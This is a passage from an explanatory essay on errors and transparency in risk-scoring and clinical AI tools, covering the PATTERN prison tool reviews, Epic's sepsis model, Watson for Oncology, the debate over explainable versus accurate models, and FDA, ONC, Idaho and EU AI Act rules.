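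The Act also requires a published review of the tool every year. For the first review, the Justice Department hired two outside consultants and gave them the developers' data and code. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) lists what they found. The department had developed PATTERN in a hurry, partly because a government shutdown had cut into the time the law allowed.

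Some of the errors were in the published points. On the scale for violent reoffending by women, criminal history should have counted for up to 10 points, but the scoring sheet allowed up to 20. For example, a woman with a correct total of 12 points, 10 of them for criminal history, should have been rated low risk on that scale. Under the sheet, she would have scored 22, which made her medium risk and disqualified her from the credits.

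A prisoner who checked her PATTERN score against the published points would have found nothing wrong, because those points contained the same mistake as the sheet. Finding the error meant going back to the analysis behind the publication. OxRec's error was in the software, and could be found by comparing it with the publication, which was correct.

The consultants found deeper problems in that analysis. The developers had counted participation in programmes when they meant to count completion, and had treated each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed programme. When the consultants corrected the data and reran the analysis, 37 of the 60 weights changed.

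The corrections would have moved 14,170 people to a different risk level, including 10.9% of men and 9.8% of women. This appears to be the source of the figure of about 14,000 in Johnson (2022), *Flaws plague tool meant help low risk federal prisoners win early release*. Many of these moves would not have affected eligibility for credits. The cutoff for eligibility is between low and medium risk, and the corrections would have moved 2,793 men down from medium to low and 2,337 up from low.

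In the first version of its report, the government promised to reassess all 14,170 people. In a corrected version, it promised to reassess only the 1,745 whose risk level had changed because of the scoring typos, since the Attorney General had not yet approved the new weights. The department said the errors had not affected anyone's credits, because the pandemic had stopped most programmes. But it had used the scores to help decide which prisoners could move to home confinement during the pandemic, and the review gives no figure for how many of those decisions the errors affected.

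The next review, the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), describes a different kind of error. The tool is a simple points table, but staff had been filling in the scoring sheets by hand, and for more than 20% of prisoners the level they recorded differed from the one a computer calculated. Staff had entered only the final level in the computer system, so researchers had to check a sample of paper files to find out why. More complicated items, such as disciplinary reports, caused the most trouble.

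The prison system automated the scoring in August 2021. This prevents arithmetic mistakes, but a programming error can now affect everyone, as it did with OxRec, so someone still has to test the software. The same review introduced a new version of the tool, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79, and reported that it overestimated general reoffending by Black women by 6% to 7% relative to white women. *Written Testimony* (2022), submitted to Congress, lists four versions of PATTERN since July 2019. The National Institute of Justice has since published a fourth yearly review.

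### Epic's sepsis model: testing a secret model by its results

Outsiders can test a secret model without its formula if they have its predictions and know what happened to the patients. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals, sold a model that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic kept the model's details private and reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

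Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

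Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Choosing another threshold could have reduced either false alarms or missed cases, but it could not have improved the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. Recalculating the model's weights from a hospital's own records might have improved the AUC.

The test showed that the model performed poorly but not why. One likely reason is that its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using Michigan records from 2018 to 2020. The AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of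 the model's apparent skill therefore came from what doctors had already noticed. A published list of inputs would have let a hospital suspect this before buying the model.

In 2022, Epic released a new version that relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, as the journalist Casey Ross reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The company also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan results apply only to the original version, so they cannot show how well the new one works.

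### Watson for Oncology: unsafe advice in internal slides

IBM knew about problems with its cancer treatment program, Watson for Oncology, that customers could not see. Ross and Swetlitz (2018) obtained internal IBM presentations from 2017 and described them in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*. The presentations included several examples of unsafe advice. In one, a 65-year-old man with lung cancer was already bleeding severely, and the program suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. A spokesperson for Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer hospital that had helped to train Watson, said this came from a test, not from the care of a real patient.

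According to the documents, doctors at the hospital had trained the program mainly on invented cases, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Its advice therefore reflected the preferences of a few specialists more than the results of treating real patients. A hospital that had known this could have asked why it should follow those specialists rather than a published guideline.

Any cancer specialist could have recognised the bleeding risk without an explanation of the program. Disclosure would have helped most with advice that merely looked reasonable, because buyers could have learned how little evidence supported it. IBM later withdrew the product, and in 2022 it sold much of its health data business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

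### How many errors does nobody find?

These four cases cannot show whether open or secret systems contain more errors, because they include only errors that somebody found. Suppose that 20 open tools and 20 secret ones each have a serious fault, and that outsiders find half of the faults in the open tools, which are easier to check, but only a tenth of those in the secret ones. The public would hear about ten failures of open tools and two of secret ones, so open tools would seem five times as unreliable even though both groups had the same number of faults.

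The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of publication. The law required annual reviews of PATTERN, OxRec had no regular review, and Epic's customers included a university whose researchers could run a large test. Reviewers found PATTERN's errors sooner than OxRec's even though both tools had published weights, which suggests that regular checks matter at least as much as publication. This interpretation is plausible, but two tools are too few to measure the effect.

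These reports also don't show how many people the errors harmed. The Dutch simulation counted combinations of answers, the PATTERN review counted changes of risk level, and the Michigan study counted missed cases and false alarms. None examined what judges, prison officials or doctors would have decided with a correct result.

The Dutch inspectors examined the code of four risk tools and found errors in one, but they had chosen those tools because they were important in probation work. To estimate how common hidden errors are, auditors would need to pick tools at random, including secret ones, and check both the code and the outcomes. They could also plant known errors in copies of the software and count how many their checks missed.

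## If a model is proven accurate, why ask for reasons?

Researchers exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model by comparing its alerts with what happened to patients, without knowing how the model worked. Some philosophers think medicine should rely on such tests and stop insisting on explanations. Alex John London made the best-known case for this in 2019, and Hatherley and colleagues quote his conclusion that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

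London notes that doctors used drugs such as aspirin and lithium without understanding how they worked, and that convincing explanations have sometimes led to treatments that harmed patients. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers also had a sensible reason to give high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped the trial early because these people were getting more lung cancer, and dying more often, than the comparison group.

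London also disputes the usual lesson of the pneumonia project. The model correctly predicted that asthmatic patients rarely died under existing care. It was dangerous only if used to decide whom to send home, a use nobody had tested. He would approve each model for particular tasks, as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses, and he warns that doctors who can read a model may mistake its associations for causes. But the researchers found the danger to asthmatic patients by reading one rule in the model. A trial would have revealed it only after asthmatic patients had gone home and got worse.

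Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this a consistency argument, because it applies the same standard of evidence to models as to other medical interventions. McCoy, Brenna and Chen (2021), in *Believing in black boxes*, reach a similar conclusion. They think explanations matter only as a means to things like better performance and trust, and they want better methods of testing. If they are right, the experiments on doctors weaken the case for explanations, since most found that adding reasons to advice made little difference.

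### Believing a result and acting on it

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) try to say when a doctor may believe an opaque model. Their example is a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. A doctor is justified in believing its doses if the program is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show this:

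- The developers have compared its results with known solutions and with real data.
- The results do not depend on some artificial feature of the model.
- Programs built and used in similar ways have a good record.
- Experts in the field have examined and approved it.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that an after-the-fact explanation only moves the problem of trust, because a doctor who relies on a second program to explain the first needs a reason to trust the second. This is a good objection to LIME and SHAP, but not to a points table, which needs no second program.

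A reliable result does not tell a doctor what to do. Suppose a program predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe, while another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction, but their choice depends on which risk they would rather take.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that facts and values are often hard to separate. The developers of a program that recommends chemotherapy may have built in an assumption about how much pain an extra month of life is worth, and neither the doctor nor the patient could tell. Durán and Jongsma want the program to rank several treatments and give information about their risks. That would help unless the same hidden assumption determined the ranking.

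The argument only works if someone has shown that the model is reliable, which is easy to take for granted. In a footnote, Durán and Jongsma describe COMPAS as "highly accurate", but in the Florida data, a formula with only two factors did about as well as COMPAS.

### Is this patient typical?

Even a well-tested model can be unreliable for a particular patient. Suppose a program chooses correctly between two drugs for 90% of the 1,000 patients in a study.

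| | Patients | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 900 | 860 (96%) |
| Kidney disease | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) |

A doctor who knows only the overall accuracy will trust the program equally for all patients, even though its predictions for those with kidney disease are less accurate than a coin toss.

London could reply that this calls for more testing, and that the researchers should have reported the two groups separately. They should have, but they can't do this for every kind of patient. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 1,024 groups, so a study of 1,000 patients would have about one person per group on average. If the screen shows that the program ignored kidney function, the doctor has a reason for caution even though nobody has studied patients exactly like hers.

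Drug trials have the same limitation. As London points out, doctors regularly treat people who differ from those in the trials, using judgment that nobody can inspect. But they usually know something about the drug that helps them do this. A doctor who can't explain how lithium steadies mood still knows that the kidneys remove it from the blood, so she will be careful with a patient whose kidneys are weak. With an opaque program, she may not even know which facts about a patient should make her careful.

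### When patients or places change

Véliz and colleagues object that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. An algorithm that stays the same can also become inaccurate when the world changes. In their example, a factory pollutes a neighbourhood and causes severe cancers. A program learns to diagnose a serious cancer when a scan of someone from that neighbourhood is unclear. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may keep making the same diagnosis, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm.

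The mistake would not show up in the hospital's records. A patient who recovers after unnecessary surgery looks like a success, and nobody sees what would have happened without the operation. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials can detect this kind of overtreatment. A doctor who knew that the program used the patient's address might have questioned its diagnoses as soon as she heard that the factory had closed.

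Like a model, a drug can stop working when its surroundings change. Penicillin no longer cures some infections because the bacteria have become resistant, and doctors responded by testing bacteria and tracking resistance. Alex John London likewise wants developers to test models on varied groups of patients, find the conditions in which they fail, and keep auditing them after hospitals start using them. Durán and Jongsma also recognise that a model's reliability depends on where it is used, and note that Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Changing conditions are therefore a strong reason to test models repeatedly and publish their inputs, but a weaker reason to require that doctors can follow the whole calculation.

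### Accurate predictions and better health

The comparison with lithium has a more serious weakness. Lithium trials measured whether patients who took the drug did better than patients who did not, whereas most tests of medical AI measure whether its predictions were correct. Hatherley and colleagues stress that evidence of accuracy can't replace evidence of benefit to patients, because a correct prediction helps a patient only if it leads somebody to do something useful.

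London agrees. Before doctors use a model, he wants trials that compare it with ordinary care and measure results that matter to patients. His position is therefore much stricter than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. By his standard, the AI Clinician is not ready for use, since nobody has tested it in such a trial. The lithium argument supports opaque models that have passed the kind of test lithium passed, and so far few have.

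Hatherley and colleagues add that a less accurate model may do more good if doctors are more willing to use it. Suppose a doctor chooses correctly 75% of the time on her own. An opaque program is right 90% of the time, but she follows it in only half of her cases. An interpretable one is right 86% of the time, and she follows it in 80% of cases. If her decision to follow a program has nothing to do with whether it is right, she will choose correctly in these shares of cases:

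$$\text{Opaque: } 0.5 \times 90\% + 0.5 \times 75\% = 82.5\%$$

$$\text{Interpretable: } 0.8 \times 86\% + 0.2 \times 75\% = 83.8\%$$

The interpretable program does better only because she uses it more. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to reject an algorithm they found opaque. They also cite interviews in which some pathologists cared less about the software's accuracy because they wanted it only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge for themselves.

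The evidence from treatment decisions is less encouraging, since intensive care doctors changed their doses by about the same amount whether or not the AI Clinician explained its advice. If the doctor in the example followed both programs half the time, the opaque one would do better, 82.5% to 80.5%. Hatherley and colleagues conclude only that greater accuracy does not automatically justify choosing an opaque system. A hospital could find out which of two programs works better by giving each to different doctors and comparing how their patients do.

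### Do critics ask more of machines than of people?

A doctor's or judge's own reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a neural network. John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. In Eric Loomis's case, for example, nobody could check the judge's statement that COMPAS had made no difference to the sentence.

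Research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, described by Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society, suggests that people mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide. That would explain why we are more suspicious of algorithms than of people, but it would not show whether that suspicion is justified.

Zerilli argues that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are and that, if so, it is a mistake to demand that AI be more transparent. Hill rejects this argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. The second claim is doubtful even if the first is true. If a clinic's old and new thermometers are both unreliable, the old one's fault is no reason to leave the new one unrepaired, especially if the new one is easier to repair.

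In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that two kinds of situation call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives some practical grounds for treating them differently. An algorithm can repeat one mistake in thousands of cases, as the faulty OxRec software did. A lawyer can cross-examine a witness but not a program. Programs also allow more exact tests than judges do, because a judge asked to sentence the same defendant twice would remember the first sentence. A lawyer with access to a program could change a defendant's age from 24 to 25 and see what happened to the score.

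Because a program is easy to run thousands of times, a hospital can also measure its accuracy far better than a doctor's, which supports London's argument. But it is still fair to ask more of a program than of a doctor when the program can do more damage and is easier to examine.

Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, attributes another reply, about institutions, to the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure. A judge's mind may be opaque, but a court makes the judge hear both sides, give reasons and face an appeal. These procedures can't reveal what moved the judge, but they give the defendant specific reasons to dispute, and a higher court can reverse the sentence if those reasons are bad. A secret score isn't subject to that process unless the court can examine it too.

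### Why punishment is different

A patient who takes lithium accepts a risk for her own benefit. She and her doctor both want her to get better, and she can usually stop taking the drug. A judge may imprison a defendant against his will to protect other people, so the defendant can't be expected to accept the sentence merely because the method behind it usually works.

Imagine a machine that gives no reasons for its selections but is right about 990 of every 1,000 people it selects. If it selects cancer patients who will benefit from a new drug, most of them would be sensible to take it. Ten would take the drug without benefiting, but they would have accepted that risk. If the machine instead selects prisoners who would commit a violent crime if released, and a parole board keeps all of them in prison, ten people who would not have committed a violent crime stay locked up. None of them can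 show that the machine is wrong about him, because it gave no reasons he could dispute.

A defender of the machine could reply that a parole board using its own judgment would probably detain many more harmless people, who would have an even better complaint. This is a strong argument for letting the machine release prisoners the board would have kept. It is less convincing when the machine detains someone the board would have released, because he suffers if the machine is wrong and has no means of challenging the mistake. Real risk scores are also far less accurate than the machine. In Broward County, about four in ten of the people COMPAS rated medium or high risk did not reoffend within two years.

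Members of two citizens' juries also seem to have been less likely to put explanation ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields, according to Hatherley and colleagues.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher whom Da Silva quotes, argues that opaque algorithms "threaten to undermine the legitimacy and fairness" of the institutions that use them. She thinks institutions owe people an explanation of the rules behind a decision and the justification for those rules. In the invented risk score, one rule adds a point for being under 25, and the justification is that young people reoffend more often. A defendant might accept that his convictions should count against him but object to serving longer because of his age, and he can make that objection only if he knows that age counts.

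Better accuracy would not answer a defendant who objects to the grounds for his sentence. A score might predict reoffending more accurately if it included people's addresses, but a court could still decide that nobody should spend longer in prison because of where they live. McCoy and colleagues' view that explanations are only a means to other ends is therefore less plausible in a courtroom. The court owes a defendant, among other things, a reason for his sentence that it is prepared to defend to him.

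### Can an institution give the reasons instead?

Maclure applies a similar principle to medicine. He would require organisations to show that they can explain and justify any algorithmic decision that affects people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. He relies on public reason, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which requires those who exercise power over other people to justify it in terms those people could reasonably accept.

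Da Silva accepts the principle but denies that it requires explainable medical AI. He argues that patients need a good reason to believe a tool is safe and effective, which institutions can provide. Many medical tools go through ethics boards, clinical trials and a regulator's review before they are sold, and a public health service may then examine their costs and benefits. Professional standards govern how doctors use them. Da Silva admits that these checks are often too weak and that some software bypasses them, but he would strengthen them rather than ban opaque tools. His argument applies at least to lower-risk tools.

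Da Silva tests his view with a hypothetical tool that has performed well on varied patients for years and leads to better health than the average doctor's decisions did. A SHAP analysis then gives strange results about which inputs mattered. He would investigate but leave the tool on the market, because the evidence that it helps patients is much stronger than the evidence that something is wrong. That seems right, particularly because SHAP's results depend on the chosen baseline.

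His argument is much less convincing for sentencing. Wisconsin's courts were using COMPAS before anyone had completed a validation study for the state, so they lacked the kind of review his argument relies on. Even from an excellent review, a defendant would learn only that the score works for most people, not why he should serve longer than the man sentenced before him.

The difference between punishment and treatment also doesn't exactly match the one between courts and hospitals. A psychiatric hospital may detain and medicate someone against her will. A patient who loses a place on a transplant list to somebody else no longer shares the hospital's aim, at least on that question. Both patients are more like a defendant than like someone choosing an antidepressant. Da Silva thinks opaque tools can help ration care if the decisions are public, rest on relevant reasons that people can be expected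 to accept, and are open to appeal. But a patient who appeals needs to know enough about the grounds for the decision to argue against them. A prison acts more like a doctor when it uses a score to offer someone a drug treatment course he is free to decline.

### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

Some critics of explainable AI want to give people something more useful than a description of how the model works. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgment, from a justification, which shows why the judgment is a good one. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, bases a proposal on this distinction. He writes about credit scoring in the European Union, but the idea can also apply to courts and hospitals.

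Górski observes that people expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the result, not a description of which neurons fired during the trial. He compares a scoring system to an expert witness. A Polish court may follow an expert's opinion, but it can't justify its judgment just by reporting that an expert decided the matter. Similarly, a bank should not be able to justify a lending decision just by citing a score. He thinks a list of weights, even an accurate one, gives most borrowers nothing they can use.

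In parole decisions, this would mean a board could not give a score of 8 as its reason for refusing a prisoner. It might refuse him because he had attacked two people in the past year and had no plan for where to live. He could then deny one of the attacks or find somewhere to live.

Wisconsin's rule after *Loomis* is already close to this, since judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and it has the same weakness. A judge can be swayed by a score and then find good reasons in the file for the same sentence. The defendant would receive a sound but incomplete justification that omits the deciding factor. The judge could instead write down a provisional decision and the reasons for it before seeing the score, then explain any change.

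If doctors had to give their own reasons for a treatment, patients would usually get what they need to decide. This rule works less well when the program recommends something the doctor would never have chosen. The doctor then has no independent reasons to give, and if she can't act without them, patients will lose the benefit of any pattern that only the program has found. Trial results would solve this problem, because "patients like you did better when doctors followed this program" is itself a justification.

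*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation of an opaque model can help clinicians justify decisions they base on it. For example, the explanation might point a doctor to a laboratory result she had overlooked, which she could then check. But if she can't confirm the reason independently, repeating it to the patient adds little. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft justifications, supported by rules written by experts. He acknowledges that these models make things up, and a fluent justification for a wrong decision would be worse than none.

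### A right to test the score

Stewart thinks people need evidence more than explanations. Someone who hears that his risk score is 0.73 may understand what happened to him and still be unable to show that it was a mistake. Stewart would give him ways to check the inputs, compare his treatment with that of similar people, and run the system again with different answers.

The last of these, which Stewart calls counterfactual interrogation, lets the person affected choose which inputs to change, unlike the counterfactual explanations that developers provide. He would have 30 days to ask for access and could run up to 50 tests on the version of the model that had scored him. He would see the new scores but not the code or the weights, so the company could keep its formula secret. If a change that should make no difference moved him across a cutoff, or shifted his rank by more than 15 percentile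 points, he would have grounds for an appeal. The organisation would then have to justify the difference, which it might be able to do.

Stewart analysed 168 legal disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, in 19 countries. In the disputes that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, while those without it won 1 of 11. Better explanations made no visible difference for people who had evidence, and all four people who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

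These figures greatly overstate what a right to evidence would achieve, as Stewart largely recognises. Lawyers prefer cases they can prove, and people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence and to win. When access was unclear, Stewart also counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such people are likely to win more often anyway. One researcher did all the coding, and the counts differ slightly between tables. The study is better evidence that explanations alone seldom win cases than that access to evidence would win them.

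The right to run tests could still be very valuable to a defendant. With Stewart's system, Glenn Rodríguez could have changed his answer to question 19 and seen the new score in minutes, without comparing his form with other prisoners'. The test would not have corrected the form, so Stewart lists the lack of a remedy as a separate failure. Tests would not have helped Jeffrey Ewert much either, because they show how a tool responds to different answers, not whether its predictions are accurate for Indigenous prisoners.

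A patient would rarely want to run 50 tests herself, and 30 days is far too long for someone with sepsis. Her doctor could run such tests before prescribing, for example by deleting a doubtful diagnosis from the record to see whether the recommended drug changes. The patient's right would matter most when a hospital or insurer had used a program to refuse her a treatment. She could find out whether a wrong entry in her file had led to the refusal, but she could not learn from testing the program whether the treatment would have worked.

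## What does the law now require?

Defendants and patients in 2026 have little of the access that Stewart proposes, and none of the laws discussed here requires an interpretable model. American law gives developers of medical software an incentive, but no obligation, to show doctors the basis of the software's advice. American courts mostly rely on decisions such as *Loomis*, though a few states have passed laws on risk scores. The European Union has created a right to an explanation, but it does not cover most treatment recommenders, and some prisoners may be unable to use it before 2030.

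### Medical software that avoids FDA review

The FDA has long regulated software for diagnosing and treating disease as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that advises doctors. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, sets out how it interprets the exemption. Software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from test equipment, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
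- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a published guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct her judgment.
- It enables her to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The exemption covers only advice to professionals. Software that recommends treatments directly to patients is a device, however good its explanations are.

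Software that fails the test is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and may require the developer to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. Developers can therefore either let doctors check the advice or let a regulator check the product. The second option is open to companies with opaque models and is close to what Alex John London recommends, although the FDA often authorises devices on less evidence than the trials he wants.

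To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information. They should state what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients. They should list the inputs and explain how to obtain them and why they matter. They should describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the evidence fits her patients. The output should show relevant facts about the individual patient and any problems, such as missing or unexpected values.

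Only the last of these has to appear with the recommendation. The rest can go in the labelling, which a busy doctor may never open. To limit this problem, the FDA advises developers to put the most relevant information first and keep further detail available. The guidance is not binding, and developers can use another approach if it still lets doctors review the basis of the recommendation.

The FDA's examples show how it applies the test:

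| Software | Device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment options for kidney failure, taken from guidelines | No | The doctor sees the guidelines, how the patient fits them and which data are missing |
| Ranked list of cancer drugs, based on clinical studies | No | The doctor gets the full studies, the basis of the ranking and the drugs' warnings |
| Ranked list of depression treatments, based on clinical studies | Yes | The full studies, the closest matches to the patient and the warnings are missing |
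| Follow-up options after a mammogram, from an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases | Yes | The doctor cannot tell which inputs it used, which ones mattered or whether the data fit her patients |
| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Yes | It gives a specific, urgent instruction |

The depression example is the most useful for understanding treatment recommenders. The doctor has enough time and knows which facts the software took from the patient's record, but she can't check the evidence behind the ranking. The FDA also objects to the missing warnings, which were absent from the list of facts in the antidepressant experiment too.

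### Why urgent advice fails the test

The FDA does not think a doctor who must act immediately will have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also notes that automation bias increases in emergencies. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the test, whatever it displays.

Whether the FDA regulates risk software can depend on how far ahead the software predicts. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the software as a device if it used the same facts to estimate the risk for the next 24 hours. The AI Clinician, which recommends doses for patients whose blood pressure may be dangerously low, would almost certainly be a device too.

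Nagendran and colleagues' experiment supports the FDA's caution, since intensive care doctors spent no longer on a case when the advice came with an explanation. But doctors with more time may not read explanations either, since clinicians in the British antibiotic experiment mostly ignored them even though the decision was less urgent. The statute's test is whether software is intended to let doctors review its advice, so a product can pass even if few doctors do.

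### Passing the test with an opaque model

The FDA wants developers to describe the basis of the advice "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". It lists machine learning as one method they might use. A company could describe a neural network's purpose, inputs, training data and test results in plain language without enabling anyone to follow the calculation.

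The software in the mammogram example failed partly because doctors could not learn which variables had most influenced its recommendations. The developer of an opaque model could try to supply this information with SHAP, but the guidance sets no standard for whether such an explanation is faithful to the model. A developer could argue that it had disclosed the key variables even if its list omitted the one that mattered most for safety, such as asthma in the pneumonia network.

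The FDA says that doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient. An interpretable model can show this directly, so a developer who uses one should find it easier to avoid device review. That incentive is weak for a company that would rather go through review than disclose its formula.

The third condition, on directing the doctor's judgment, affects what patients learn about their alternatives. Software that gives one specific answer normally fails it. But in the 2026 guidance, the FDA says it won't enforce device rules against software that meets the other conditions and gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. This makes sense when only one drug is reasonable, but a doctor who sees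 one name on the screen may not realise that the developer decided there were no other reasonable options.

### The end of the federal model card

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, required many developers to make disclosures whether or not they wanted the FDA exemption. It applied to electronic health record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals when ONC adopted the rule, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

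From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give its users 31 pieces of information about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered: who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. This disclosure, which people in the field called a "model card", described the tool as a whole and did not explain the tool's output for any one patient. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

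ONC then proposed to abolish the model card in a broader rule called HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification requirements. The final version removes only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still abolishes the model card (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, except for a few amendments that start on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. In early December 2026, the model card requirement is therefore still in force but will end within weeks.

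When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Clinicians in experiments often made little use of explanations, which gives the first reason some support if "utility" means helping a doctor with the patient in front of her. But a model card is more useful to the people who choose a hospital's software. They have weeks to read it, and they can ask for a local test if the developer validated the tool on very different patients.

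A model card that listed Epic's own accuracy figures for its original sepsis model would have misled hospitals unless it also showed how Epic had obtained them. HTI-1 required developers to disclose their validation methods, but a hospital still needed its own data to find out whether a tool worked there.

After HTI-5, a hospital can still demand the same information in a contract. A large university hospital probably has enough bargaining power to get it, but a small rural one may not. The FDA guidance covers much of the same information. It is less helpful to a hospital buying an urgent tool such as a sepsis alert, because that tool would not qualify for the exemption however much doctors were told about it.

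### What Idaho's law adds to *Loomis*

*Loomis* and *Malenchik* limit what judges may do with a risk score, but neither gives defendants access to the formula. A legislature can go further. Section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code, which the state passed in 2019, covers tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or endanger the community if released before trial. It has three main rules:

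- The public may inspect, audit and test the records and data that the developer used to build or validate the tool.
- If a court has considered a score, the parties may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's own score.
- Nobody who built or uses the tool may invoke trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case.

The second rule removes what Cen and colleagues call the privatization of proof, because a defendant does not have to show that the formula is faulty before he can see it. With a points system, he would learn how much each factor had added to his score, and his lawyer could work out how correcting a mistake in his record would change it. The first rule helps show whether the tool works for people like him, because researchers can test it on groups the developer ignored.

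But a model can be transparent under this law and still be hard to understand. If Idaho's courts used a neural network, a defendant's lawyer would need an expert to interpret it, and may have little time to find one because bail hearings often take place within days of an arrest. The public right to audit helps because one organisation can examine the tool once on behalf of everybody.

Idaho's law also applies only before trial. It would not have helped Eric Loomis, whose score appeared in a presentence report, or Glenn Rodríguez, whose score went to a parole board. Regular reviews, like those that California and the First Step Act require, can find faults in a tool that a defendant could not find from his own score. A law that combined Idaho's access rules with such reviews would help find mistakes in both the tool and individual scores, but it would still need to make somebody responsible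 for correcting them.

### What the EU's AI Act requires for courts and hospitals

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. A system can count as high-risk because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use.

Annex III covers tools that law enforcement authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. Under the Act, these authorities include bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so prisons and probation services count. A separate entry covers AI that helps judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Since February 2025, the Act has banned tools that assess the risk of a person committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment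 based on objective facts directly linked to a crime.

Articles 13 and 14 are the main rules on understanding high-risk systems. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it properly. The developers' instructions must include the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output.

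Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, watch for automation bias, and ignore or reverse the result. OxRec would have had difficulty meeting this standard because the probation officers knew so little about how it worked.

Neither article bans opaque models. "Sufficiently transparent" could describe a readable points table, or a neural network with good instructions and a heat map. Technical standards should eventually make the requirement more precise. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites the delay in preparing those standards as one of its main reasons for postponing these rules.

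### The right to an explanation

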